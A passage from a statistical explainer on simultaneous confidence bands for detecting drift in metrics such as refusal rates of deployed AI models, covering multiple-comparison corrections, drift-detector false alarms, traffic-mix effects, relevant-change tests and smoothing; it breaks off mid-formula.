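# Simultaneous confidence bands for monitoring drift in deployed AI models

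## Why watching many metrics over time produces false drift alarms

A simultaneous confidence band is a region around one or more estimated curves that contains the true curves, along their whole length, with a stated probability, usually 95%. An ordinary confidence interval applies that probability to only one value at one time. The difference matters to teams that run AI models because they track many measurements for months, and a few always look unusual by chance. A team that treats each of these as a change in the model will investigate changes that never happened.

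### Metrics, slices and the usual dashboard

A deployed model, such as a chat assistant or a coding tool, is one that people outside its development team use for real work. Tests before release cannot fully reproduce that use, so a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), calls for measurement after release as well. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) mentions possible changes in the prompts, the user population, the documents a retrieval system searches, the model itself after an update, and the refusal policy.

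To notice such shifts, a team computes metrics, which are rates or average scores that describe the model's behaviour, such as the share of requests it refuses, the share of answers containing invented facts, or the error rate for one group of users. The metric curve is a metric's true value over time. Drift is a change in that curve, as opposed to random variation in the team's estimates of it.

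Most teams also compute each metric separately on slices of the traffic, such as one language or one topic, because an overall average can hide a fault that affects few users. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that a system can pass the standard checks on errors, speed and availability while giving systematically wrong answers to one group. Something similar happened in spring 2026, when users of the coding tool Claude Code complained for about six weeks of worse answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that each change affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule.

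*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes the usual dashboard, in which a judge (a language model that scores the outputs of the monitored model) rates each interaction and someone is paged when the rolling average of the scores falls. Li found that a common form of the underlying test, a rolling z-test at the 5% level, raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Teams can't solve this by dropping separate tests for each topic, because a pooled test can miss a real fault. When Li simulated a mild fault confined to one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, while a monitor with a separate test per topic did.

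False alarms waste people's time and lead them to ignore the monitor. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) describes a catalogue of automated deployment checks in which the false-positive rate is the main sign of a bad check. Measuring noise seems less common elsewhere. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues report called recording monitoring uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored."

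### The arithmetic of 1,040 intervals

Suppose a chat service's team divides its traffic into 40 slices, scores 2,000 requests per slice each week for 26 weeks, and records the share that the model refuses. The true refusal rate is 3% in every slice and every week, and the team knows this baseline. Because the true rate never changes, any drift alarm is false.

In one slice and one week the team expects 60 refusals. The standard error of the estimated rate, which measures its typical chance deviation, is

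$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{2000}} \approx 0.0038,$$

or 0.38 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, here about 0.75 points. Most weeks the interval contains 3%. But in a week that happens to bring 80 refusals the estimate is 4.0%, the interval runs from about 3.1% to 4.9%, and the team gets an alarm.

A 95% confidence interval misses the true value 5% of the time by design. A team that checks one metric on 40 slices every week for 26 weeks computes 1,040 intervals, so it should expect about 52 false alarms, or two a week, even if the model has not changed. With five metrics, it should expect about 260.

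The expected count of 52 holds however the slices are related. The chance of at least one false alarm does depend on that, and it is easiest to compute if all the estimates are independent:

- for one slice over 26 weeks, $1 - 0.95^{26}$, or about 74%;
- for all 40 slices in one week, $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or about 87%;
- for all slices and weeks together, $1 - 0.95^{1040}$, which differs from certainty by less than one part in $10^{23}$.

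In practice, slices overlap. A medical question in Spanish counts towards both the Spanish and medical slices, so an odd week in one tends to be an odd week in the other, and false alarms come in clusters. The average number of false alarms is still 52, but clustered alarms look more like a real event than scattered ones do.

False alarms waste effort and can also hide real drift. Suppose the refusal rate of one slice really rises to 4% in the last two weeks. That adds one or two alarms to the fifty or so that chance has already produced, and nothing on the dashboard distinguishes them.

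### From pointwise intervals to a simultaneous band

The intervals above are pointwise: their 5% error rate holds at one time for one metric on one slice. Write $p_s(t)$ for the true refusal rate of slice $s$ at time $t$, $\hat p_s(t)$ for its estimate and $\mathrm{se}_s(t)$ for the standard error. A pointwise interval satisfies, for each single choice of $s$ and $t$,

$$P\big(|\hat p_s(t) - p_s(t)| \le 1.96\,\mathrm{se}_s(t)\big) \approx 0.95.$$

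A simultaneous band satisfies a stricter condition:

$$P\big(|\hat p_s(t) - p_s(t)| \le c\,\mathrm{se}_s(t)\ \text{for all } s \text{ and all } t\big) \approx 0.95.$$

Because "for all" is now inside the probability, one miss in any slice at any time counts as a failure of the whole band. The critical value $c$, which is the number of standard errors the band extends on each side of the estimate, therefore has to be larger than 1.96. In *Simultaneous Sieve Estimation and Inference for Time-Varying Nonlinear Time Series Regression*, Ding and Zhou (2025) divide the error at every point by its standard error and choose $c$ so that the largest absolute value stays below it with the desired probability. Their theorems describe the limit as the series grows longer, so the actual probability for a series of ordinary length can differ from the stated one.

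The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm among all comparisons. On the hypothetical dashboard, which tracks 40 slices over 26 weeks, it is almost 100%. A correct simultaneous band lowers it to 5%.

The oldest way to find a suitable $c$ is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error equally among the comparisons. With 1,040 comparisons, each interval may miss the true value with probability 0.05/1,040, or about 0.00005, which gives a critical value of about 4.07 under the normal distribution. The half-width of each interval grows from 0.75 to about 1.55 percentage points, so a refusal rate that rises from 3% to 4% for a single week will now usually go unnoticed. The correction is valid however the errors are related, but its intervals are wider than necessary when slices overlap or neighbouring estimates share data. It also requires a finite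 list of comparisons, so it cannot cover every point on a continuous curve.

A confidence band for a slice's refusal rate, plotted against time, can be used to test for drift. If a horizontal line fits inside the band from the first week to the last, the data are compatible with a constant refusal rate. If no horizontal line fits, we conclude that the slice has drifted. This happens when the highest point of the band's lower edge is above the lowest point of its upper edge.

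With 40 slices there are 40 bands, and the flat line may sit at a different height in each. If no slice drifts, every true curve is a flat line. With probability 95%, the bands contain all the true curves, in which case a flat line fits inside every band and the team sees no alarm. The familywise error rate is therefore at most 5%.

Two pointwise 95% intervals stop overlapping when their estimates are more than about 3.92 standard errors apart. Without any drift, the highest and lowest of 26 independent weekly estimates differ by about that much on average. Treating any two non-overlapping intervals as evidence of drift would therefore produce false alarms in roughly half of the 40 slices if none had drifted.

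Ding and Zhou use a slightly different version of the test. They first estimate the function assuming it does not change over time, then check whether that estimate fits inside the band. This works because an estimate that uses the whole period is much more precise than a weekly one. In the chat service, a 26-week average uses 52,000 requests per slice and has a standard error of about 0.07 points, a fifth of the weekly figure, so its error is small compared with the width of the band.

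### Local stationarity in plain terms

Each of the 26 weeks is observed only once, so a statistician has to estimate how much week 14's refusal rate varies by chance partly from weeks 13 and 15. This is reasonable only if neighbouring weeks resemble each other.

A series is stationary if its statistical behaviour, such as its average, its spread and the relation between successive observations, never changes. This is too strict an assumption for monitoring drift, because a stationary series cannot drift. The bands of Ding and Zhou use a weaker assumption, local stationarity, which allows the behaviour to change smoothly, so that the series looks stable over any short period. Daily temperatures, for example, differ greatly between January and July but vary around a nearly constant level within any one week.

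In the chat service, a refusal rate that rises from 3.0% to 3.6% over half a year moves by about 0.02 percentage points a week, far less than the weekly standard error of 0.38 points. Averaging a few neighbouring weeks then reduces the noise and distorts the curve very little. The amount of noise may change slowly too, for instance as users gradually turn to harder questions. But if a new model version raises the refusal rate from 3% to 5% overnight, the weeks before the update carry no information about the level after it, and an average across the update matches neither level. Local stationarity therefore allows slow drift but not sudden jumps, which is a problem because updates are among the most likely reasons for a deployed model to change.

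### An experiment with thirty days and no drift

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tested how often the drift detection tools that teams use raise false alarms. The test used the Adult Income data, a standard table of about 30,000 people with 14 features such as age. On each of 30 simulated days, a detector compared a random batch of rows with a fixed reference set. The batches came from the reference distribution, so every alarm was false. Singh varied the batch size from 50 to 500 and repeated each setting with five random seeds.

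The population stability index (PSI), common in credit scoring, sorts values into bins, multiplies the difference between each bin's current and reference shares by the logarithm of their ratio, and sums the results. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between the current and reference cumulative distributions, one feature at a time. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) compare whole rows, and adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell current rows from reference rows. The table gives each detector's average number of days with a false alarm, out of 30.

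| Detector | Batch of 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, threshold 0.2 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| KS, standard | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| KS, Bonferroni | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LSDD, standard | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| LSDD, Bonferroni | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| MMD, standard | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
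| MMD, Bonferroni | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

With batches of 50, the PSI gave a false alarm every day because its threshold does not change with batch size. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) uses the fact that the index, suitably scaled by the two sample sizes, approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bins. For ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9 divided by the batch size. At a batch of 50 that is 0.18, just under Singh's threshold of 0.2, and a single feature crosses the threshold on about 35% of days. With 14 features, at least one crosses it almost every day.

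For batches of 100, the approximation predicts about 7 alarm days, but Singh counted 29. Rare categories that leave some bins nearly empty are a likely cause of the gap, though Singh does not examine this. The problem with fixed cut-offs was already known in credit scoring. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports that the proper critical value falls as the sample size grows and rises with the number of groups. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) adds that fixed cut-offs also miss real changes too often in large samples.

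Singh's statements about the Bonferroni correction deserve less trust. Singh writes that the correction substantially reduces false alarms but lowers sensitivity. In the full tables, however, the false alarm counts for KS, LSDD and MMD, and their standard deviations, are identical with and without the correction at all ten batch sizes. The table of detection rates has no Bonferroni rows, so no figures support the claimed loss of sensitivity. Singh also gives the corrected threshold, 0.05 divided by 14, as about 0.007, when it is 0.0036.

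The KS counts may be low because the "standard" runs already contained a correction for multiple tests. Fourteen uncorrected tests at the 5% level should produce an alarm on about half of all days, roughly 15 in 30, but Singh counted fewer than one. One of the libraries Singh lists is alibi-detect. According to Seldon's documentation for it, *Kolmogorov-Smirnov*, the detector combines the features through either Bonferroni or a more lenient rule that tolerates an expected share of false positives. Bonferroni is the default in the source code. If the runs did contain a correction, the low KS counts are evidence in its favour. This cannot explain the results for MMD and LSDD, which make one test a day on all features together. For these two methods, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.007 should have removed about six in seven false alarms, but it removed none.

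The evidence still clearly shows that a threshold chosen without regard to sample size can fail every day for a month, though it concerns tabular inputs, not the outputs of a language model. Judging monitors by false alarms alone can also be misleading. MMD raised very few, but it missed every drift that Singh injected, even a shift of 20 years in the age feature.

A correction for multiple comparisons is only as reliable as the description of normal behaviour it uses. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, tracked several internal statistics of a small language model during further training and corrected the alarm threshold for the number of statistics. The monitor was calibrated on only two healthy runs, and it still raised a false alarm on a healthy run outside the calibration set.

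The multiplier bootstrap estimates a critical value from the data. It multiplies residuals, or sums of them, by random normal numbers to simulate how large the biggest chance deviation tends to be. It can therefore account for overlap between slices, whereas the Bonferroni correction is set for the worst case. Whether a team should rely on the bootstrap depends on whether it achieves its stated error rate with 2,000 requests a week and a metric as rare as a 3% refusal rate. It also depends on whether production traffic, where the same users return and models change overnight, meets the conditions required for that error rate to hold.

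## Choosing the metrics, the slices and the meaning of "no drift"

A team has to decide what it wants to detect before it draws any band. The refusal rate can rise over half a year even though the model treats every type of request exactly as before. Whether that counts as drift depends on which rate the team estimates and what it compares the rate with. If the team picks its slices or its baseline after looking at the curves, the 5% familywise error rate no longer holds, because every comparison it looked at and dropped was another chance for a false alarm.

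### Safety metrics from production traffic

Xie starts from the record of one interaction, which contains the prompt, the response and any feedback from the user or a tool. A scoring function turns each record into a number. For refusals, the score is 1 if the model refused and 0 otherwise, and the metric is the average score.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives several production figures of this kind. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of the users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. By its estimate, a model update cut the rate of responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80%, depending on the topic.

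The shares of users and messages describe the people who use the service, and only the rate of unsatisfactory responses describes the model, so a team that plots both on one dashboard should label them differently. The share of users can also rise when the share of messages does not. If people start sending twice as many messages a week, the share of users with at least one worrying message roughly doubles, even though each message is no more likely to be worrying than before.

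OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the figures for such rare events. Suppose a classifier looks for something present in 0.01% of messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. About ten in eleven of its flags are false. If the rate of false flags rises from 0.10% to 0.12%, the share of messages flagged rises by twice the true rate. Because of differences like this, OpenAI says, its later figures may not be comparable with these. A single set of estimates cannot show drift, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, hoped that the company would publish updated figures within six months or a year.

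### A regression model for one metric

Ding and Zhou's bands come from a regression model that separates time from the properties of each observation:

$$Y_i = m_0(t_i) + m_1(t_i, X_{1,i}) + \dots + m_r(t_i, X_{r,i}) + \varepsilon_i, \qquad t_i = i/n.$$

In monitoring terms, $Y_i$ is the score of request $i$, and $t_i$ is its place in the period, running from 0 to 1. The covariates $X_{j,i}$ are measured properties of the request, such as the length of the prompt or the number of earlier turns in the conversation. The trend $m_0$ depends on time alone. Each function $m_j$ gives the amount by which covariate $j$ raises or lowers the expected score, which may change over time. The noise $\varepsilon_i$ averages zero whatever the covariates are, but its variance may depend on them and on time. The variance has to be allowed to change for yes-or-no scores, because a score that records refusals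 has variance $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the refusal rate.

Ding and Zhou applied the model to 730 days of hospital admissions for circulatory and respiratory illness in Hong Kong, with sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and dust as covariates. Admissions can rise because the air gets dirtier or because the same air does more harm. They tested whether each pollutant's effect stayed constant over time and rejected this for all three (p = 0.01, 0.01 and 0.03). An AI model's refusal rate can likewise rise because users make riskier requests or because the AI model refuses more of the same requests.

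The three rejections do not by themselves prove that the pollutants became more or less harmful. With several covariates, the data cannot determine how much of the average belongs to the trend and how much to each function $m_j$, so Ding and Zhou require every $m_j$ to average zero at each moment. The trend $m_0(t)$ then equals the overall expected score at time $t$, so it moves whenever the covariates do. The functions $m_j$ also shift, because their zero point is the current average. If Hong Kong had more dust in winter, the centred effect of dust would vary with the season even if dust were equally harmful all year.

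A team can avoid the problem by looking at the sum of all the terms at fixed covariate values. With a single covariate, this sum is one function $m(t,x)$, the expected score at time $t$ of a request with property $x$, and it does not depend on how common such requests are. A category such as request type has no natural scale along which a function could be smooth, so the simplest equivalent is a separate curve for each type.

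The model also assumes that covariate effects add up. If a chat assistant refuses medical questions more often only when they are in Spanish, adding a language effect to a topic effect can't describe the pattern, so the team needs a slice for medical questions in Spanish.

### Traffic mix and model behaviour

Suppose that one slice of the invented chat service contains two types of request. The model refuses 2% of ordinary requests and 10% of sensitive ones, and neither rate changes during the 26 weeks. At the start 90% of the requests are ordinary, and at the end 70% are. The overall refusal rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by the mix:

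$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 2.8\%, \qquad 0.7 \times 2\% + 0.3 \times 10\% = 4.4\%.$$

A narrow enough band around the overall refusal rate will correctly show drift, because users meet more refusals than before, even though the model's behaviour has not changed. In Ding and Zhou's terms, $m_0$ rises from 2.8% to 4.4%, while the centred effect of a sensitive request falls from +7.2 to +5.6 percentage points. A test on either quantity could reject its null hypothesis.

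The opposite error, in which a change in the mix hides real drift, is more dangerous. If the mix moves from 70/30 to 90/10 while the refusal rate for ordinary requests nearly doubles, from 2% to 3.8%, the overall rate stays at 4.4%.

One remedy is to standardise to a fixed mix. The team chooses weights $w_k$ for the request types once and monitors

$$p^{\mathrm{std}}(t) = \sum_k w_k\, q_k(t),$$

where $q_k(t)$ is the refusal rate for type $k$ at time $t$. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the standardised rate stays at 2.8% in the first example and rises from 2.8% to 4.4% in the second, which is what a team interested in behaviour would want.

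Standardising makes the estimate much less precise when a type with a large weight becomes rare. If the fixed mix is 70/30 but only 20 of this week's 2,000 requests are sensitive, 30% of the estimate depends on those 20 requests. The estimate's standard error is then about 2.0 percentage points, five times that of the ordinary weekly rate. If a type disappears, the team cannot estimate the standardised rate. The weights should therefore be close to the mix of traffic the team expects, and very rare types are better merged.

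A fixed-weight average can also hide changes that cancel out. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a rise of 0.2 points for ordinary requests offsets a fall of 1.8 points for sensitive ones. Drawing a separate band for each request type (conditioning on request type) reveals both changes, but it doubles the number of curves from 40 to 80 if every slice has two types, and the less common type has little data. At a 90/10 mix, the weekly rate for sensitive requests is estimated from 200 requests and has a standard error of 2.1 points.

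Both remedies remove only the differences that the team's types capture. If sensitive requests gradually become more extreme, the refusal rate within that type will rise even though the model hasn't changed. The team should also assign types from the request alone, since a type that depends on the response would hide part of the change the team wants to detect. Xie notes that users adapt to earlier responses, so mix and behaviour are not fully separate. People who are refused may rephrase their question and send it again. A stricter model can therefore change its own traffic, and a standardised rate leaves out that part of its effect.

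### Three meanings of "no drift"

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the statement that the data may or may not contradict. For a monitor the null hypothesis is "no drift", which can mean at least three things. Write $L_s(t)$ and $U_s(t)$ for the lower and upper edges of the band for slice $s$. The decision rules are:

- The curve equals a stated baseline $b_s(t)$. The team raises an alarm if the baseline leaves the band at any time, so that $b_s(t) < L_s(t)$ or $b_s(t) > U_s(t)$. Ding and Zhou call this a test of exact form.
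- The curve is constant, at whatever level. The team raises an alarm if no horizontal line fits inside the band.
- The curve stays within a tolerance $\Delta$ of the baseline. The team raises an alarm if the whole band lies outside the tolerance zone at some time, so that $L_s(t) > b_s(t) + \Delta$ or $U_s(t) < b_s(t) - \Delta$.

The rules can give different results on the same data. Suppose smoothing over several weeks gives each band a half-width of 0.6 points, the baseline is 3% and the tolerance is 0.5 points.

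| Estimated refusal rate over 26 weeks | Equal to 3%? | Constant? | Within 0.5 points of 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 2.9% to 3.9% | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Rises from 2.6% to 3.9% | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Steady at 4.3% | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Rises from 3.0% to 4.4% | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

A test for constancy would miss an update that raised the refusal rate just before the record began, because the curve would be flat from the start. This could have happened in the slice that stays at 4.3% throughout. Comparing the slice with a baseline from an earlier period would reveal the change.

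A team can apply all three rules to the same bands. If the baseline is a known number, the familywise error rate stays at 5% or less, because none of the rules can raise a false alarm while the bands contain all the true curves.

Ding and Zhou also describe a test of whether $m_j(t,x)$ is the product of a function of time and a function of the covariate. For a combined curve $m(t,x)$, this form would mean that refusal rates rise by the same proportion for short and long prompts. Rejecting this form suggests that the change affects some requests more than others.

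Teams that only need to know whether the mean score is constant can use a CUSUM test instead of a band. The test adds up the deviations of the scores from their overall average. This running total stays small if the mean is constant and grows large if it is not. *Self-Normalization for CUSUM-based Change Detection in Locally Stationary Time Series* (Heinrichs, 2025) constructs a version that detects both sudden and gradual changes while the noise level varies over time. *A Functional Central Limit Theorem for Locally Stationary Time Series* (2026) uses a bootstrap to obtain critical values for such a test. Unlike a band, the test does not show when the mean changed or by how much.

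### Changes too small to matter

No real refusal rate stays at exactly 3% for half a year, so the first two null hypotheses are almost always false, and whether a test rejects them depends mainly on the amount of data. If a service scores 2 million requests per slice each week instead of 2,000, the standard error is 0.012 points. A rise from 3.00% to 3.05% then falls outside even a band with the Bonferroni critical value of 4.07 and correctly triggers an alarm, although nobody would roll back a model over one extra refusal in 2,000 requests.

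Statisticians call a change "relevant" if it is large enough to matter for the purpose. *Detecting relevant changes in the mean of non-stationary processes* (Dette and Wu, 2018) gives an example from financial forecasting. A forecaster who detects a change usually discards the older data. This removes a bias but increases random error because fewer data remain, so forecasts may get worse after a small change. A monitoring team that resets its baseline whenever it detects a trivial change has the same problem.

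Under Dette and Wu's null hypothesis, a curve may differ from its starting value by more than a set amount, but only for a limited share of the time. For instance, a team could accept deviations above 0.5 points on up to 10% of the 182 days, or about 18 days. This suits metrics for which a short deviation is harmless, but not those for which a single bad week is serious.

Dette and Wu say that the thresholds, which are not statistical quantities, must come from discussion with practitioners. They suggest a relative tolerance, such as 10% of the starting value, because it is easier to choose. The choice between a relative and a fixed tolerance matters when slices have different rates. A fixed tolerance of 0.5 percentage points lets a refusal rate of 0.5% double, but it lets a rate of 10% grow by only a twentieth.

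Bücher, Dette and Heinrichs (2020), in *Are deviations in a gradually varying mean relevant?*, study the simpler null hypothesis that the deviation from the baseline never exceeds $\Delta$. They show that the band rule is valid for this hypothesis but too cautious. With a band of constant half-width $h$, the rule raises an alarm only if the largest estimated deviation exceeds $\Delta + h$. The half-width allows for a large error anywhere along the curve, but a curve within the tolerance is likely to cause a false alarm only where it comes close to the limit. The paper's refined test first estimates when the curve is close to the limit, then computes a critical value for those periods alone.

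The refined test can detect violations much more often than the band rule. In one of their simulations, the true curve departed from its target by up to 2 units, the tolerance was 1.75, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. With 500 independent observations, the band rule detected the violation in 18.5% of runs and the refined test in 73.6%. With 1,000 observations, the rates were 94.2% and 99.7%. When they set the tolerance to 2, so that any alarm was false, the band rule raised none in 1,000 runs at any sample size, although its permitted false-alarm rate was 5%.

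Bücher and colleagues also tested July temperatures at eight Australian weather stations against each station's average up to 1950. The refined test found deviations of more than 0.5 degrees at six stations, more than 1 degree at four and more than 1.5 degrees at two. The band rule found none of these. The method also estimates when the curve first left the tolerance zone. The estimates for Melbourne were 1968 for a tolerance of 0.5 degrees and 1976 for 1 degree.

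For the chat service the advantage is less certain, because the refined test handles one curve at a time. With 40 slices, the team would have to run each test at a level of 0.05/40, or 0.125%, and could not use the overlap between slices as a joint band can. The team would need to simulate both methods on its own traffic to find out which detects more drift. *Gradual changes in functional time series* (2024) provides part of a joint test, a bootstrap for the largest deviation over time and over a whole curve observed at each time.

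A team can claim that a slice stayed within the tolerance only if the whole band lies inside the tolerance zone from beginning to end. The absence of an alarm is not enough. A band with a half-width of 0.6 points can never fit within a tolerance of 0.5, however steady the estimates are. Such a slice is either in violation or undecided, and a dashboard should not colour undecided slices green.

### Where the baseline comes from

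Bücher and colleagues consider three baselines: the value at the start, the average over an early period, and the average over the whole period. The whole-period average is the most precise, but drift shifts it. If a refusal rate rises steadily from 3% to 4%, its average is 3.5%, so the largest deviation is 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1 point from the starting value. The starting value avoids this problem but is the hardest to estimate, because only the data just after the start are informative about it. The average over an early period is usually the better compromise, as long as the metric was stable then. *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (2025) also considers the average before a given date as a baseline, with the Paris agreement's 1.5 degrees as the tolerance.

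Pre-release test scores are a poor baseline for production. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI explains that it built its "Production Benchmarks" around cases its models did not yet handle well, and that the error rates do not represent average production traffic.

Any baseline estimated from data has its own error. The theory of Bücher and colleagues requires this error to be negligible next to the largest error of the estimated curve. An early-period average meets this condition in the limit as the record grows, but half a year of data can be far from that limit. Suppose that each value of the smoothed curve is estimated from about six weeks of data, or 12,000 requests, and has a standard error of 0.16 points. A baseline from four earlier weeks has a larger standard error, 0.19 points. The standard error of the difference is 0.25 points, so a band that accounts for the baseline's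 error is almost 60% wider than one that treats the baseline as known. With a baseline from 26 earlier weeks, the band is only 11% wider.

This error also affects every later week in the same direction. If the baseline is 0.4 points too low, the metric will look high for the whole half-year, just as it would under lasting drift. The safest course is to draw the band around the difference between the curve and the baseline, as Bücher and colleagues do, and to use the bootstrap to simulate the errors in both together.

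### How finely to slice

Smaller slices reveal failures that a larger slice would dilute. Suppose a fault raises the refusal rate from 3% to 13%, but only for a tenth of the requests in a slice. The rate for the whole slice rises by 1 percentage point, which is less than the Bonferroni half-width of 1.55 points, so the team will probably miss the fault.

Now suppose the team splits every slice into ten parts of 200 requests each. The standard error for one part is 1.2 points. The number of weekly comparisons grows from 1,040 to 10,400, which raises the Bonferroni critical value from 4.07 to about 4.57. The interval extends 5.5 points to each side, so the rise of 10 points in the affected part will usually be detectable. If a fault instead raises the rate by 2 points everywhere, it will usually be detectable in the undivided slices but almost never in any one small part.

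Most of the loss from finer slicing comes from the smaller samples. Splitting a slice into ten makes the standard error 3.2 times as large, whereas making ten times as many comparisons raises the critical value by only 12%. In general, when a fault affects a share $f$ of a slice, monitoring a smaller slice that matches the fault exactly improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $1/\sqrt{f}$. The additional comparisons reduce this gain only slightly. A team can therefore monitor large and small slices at once, using a joint band that allows for their overlap.

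The gain depends on guessing where faults will occur. Sensible slices are the groups that a failure would harm most and the traffic that a separate system handles, such as one language or one retrieval source. Combined slices, such as medical questions in Spanish, catch faults that neither the language slice nor the topic slice would show clearly, but 10 languages and 10 topics already make 100 combinations, many of them nearly empty.

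Metrics for rare events can be split into far fewer slices. A rate of 0.01% of messages, like OpenAI's figure for signs of psychosis or mania, produces about one case every five weeks in a slice with 2,000 scored requests a week. To estimate such a rate with a standard error of a fifth of its value, a team needs about 25 cases, or 250,000 messages, which one slice would take nearly two and a half years to collect. The team therefore has to pool traffic across slices or score far more of it.

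## Estimating each metric as a smooth curve

Weekly averages are the simplest estimate of a metric curve. Averaging over a longer period gives a steadier estimate but can flatten a real change. Two common methods of averaging are kernel smoothing, which averages the scores near each moment, and sieve regression, which fits a sum of simple curves to the whole record.

### Local linear smoothing

Zhou and Wu (2010), in *Simultaneous inference of linear models with time varying coefficients*, construct simultaneous bands for regression coefficients that change over time. A mean that changes over time, such as a refusal rate, is the simplest case. Karmakar, Richter and Wu (2020), in *Simultaneous Inference for Time-Varying Models*, extend such bands to a wider class of models, including models of financial volatility. Both use local linear smoothing. To estimate the curve at time $t$, the team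 takes these steps:

1. Choose a bandwidth $b$, the half-width of the time window as a fraction of the whole period, and take all requests within $b$ of $t$.
2. Give each request a weight that is largest at $t$ and falls to zero at the edge of the window. A common choice is the Epanechnikov kernel, $K(u) = \tfrac34(1-u^2)$ for $|u| \le 1$, where $u$ is the distance from $t$ divided by $b$.
3. Fit a straight line to the scores by weighted least squares.
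4. Take the height of the line at $t$ as the estimate, then move to the next $t$.

In symbols, the estimate $\hat m(t)$ is the value of $a$ that, together with a slope $s$, minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n K\!\left(\frac{t_i - t}{b}\right)\big(Y_i - a - s\,(t_i - t)\big)^2.$$

The estimate is always a weighted sum of the scores, $\hat m(t) = \sum_i w_i(t)\,Y_i$, where the weights satisfy $\sum_i w_i(t) = 1$ and $\sum_i w_i(t)(t_i - t) = 0$.

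If the scores are independent, the variance of the estimate is about $0.6\,p(1-p)/(nb)$, where $p$ is the refusal rate and 0.6 is the integral of $K^2$. In the invented chat service, with its 52,000 requests per slice, a bandwidth of $b = 0.1$ gives a window that is 5.2 weeks long and contains 10,400 requests. Those near its edges count for little, so the estimate is as precise as a plain average of $52{,}000 \times 0.1/0.6$, or about 8,700 requests. The standard error is

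$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{8{,}700}} \approx 0.0018,$$

or 0.18 percentage points, about half the weekly figure of 0.38. If requests depend on each other, for example because the same users return, it can be larger.

The bandwidth also determines which changes a monitor can detect. If the refusal rate rises from 3% to 4% for one week, the smoothed curve rises by only 0.28 percentage points, or 1.6 standard errors, while the plain weekly rate rises by the full point, or 2.6 standard errors. If the rise lasts six weeks, the smoothed curve reaches 4% midway through, about 5.5 standard errors above the old level. A bandwidth of 0.1 therefore suits changes that last a month or more.

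### Sieve regression

Ding and Zhou start from a fixed list of functions $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_c$, such as polynomials of increasing degree, and approximate the curve by a weighted sum of them:

$$m(t) \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{c} \beta_\ell\,\phi_\ell(t), \qquad \hat\beta = (W^\top W)^{-1} W^\top Y.$$

Row $i$ of the matrix $W$ holds the values of the $c$ functions at time $t_i$, and $Y$ holds the scores, so the fit is ordinary least squares. If the model includes covariates, the functions also include products of a function of time and a function of a covariate.

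The number of functions $c$ controls the smoothness of the curve, as the bandwidth does. A small $c$ gives a stiff curve, while a large $c$ gives one that follows rapid changes but also noise. If the scores are independent with constant variance, the estimate's variance averages $p(1-p)\,c/n$ over the period. Six functions therefore give the same average precision as a bandwidth of 0.1, because $n/c = 52{,}000/6$ is again about 8,700.

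Sieves have an advantage when the true curve is very smooth. If the curve has $k$ continuous derivatives, the approximation error shrinks like $c^{-k}$, whereas the error of local linear smoothing shrinks only like $b^2$ no matter how smooth the curve is. Three or four functions may be enough for a gentle drift. But every coefficient depends on the whole record, so a disturbance in week 5 can alter the fitted curve in week 20. By contrast, a kernel estimate with $b = 0.1$ uses only data within 2.6 weeks of the time being estimated.

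### Smoothing bias

Averaging over nearby requests makes the estimate at a peak too low. Suppose one slice's refusal rate climbs steadily from 3% to 4% over three weeks and falls back over the next three. With $b = 0.1$, the requests that determine the estimate at the peak are on average about a week away from it, when the true rate was a third of a percentage point lower. The estimate therefore averages about 3.7%, and an ordinary 95% interval around it contains the true peak only 64% of the time.

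For a smooth curve, the bias of the local linear estimate away from the ends is approximately

$$\frac{b^2}{2}\,\mu_2\,m''(t),$$

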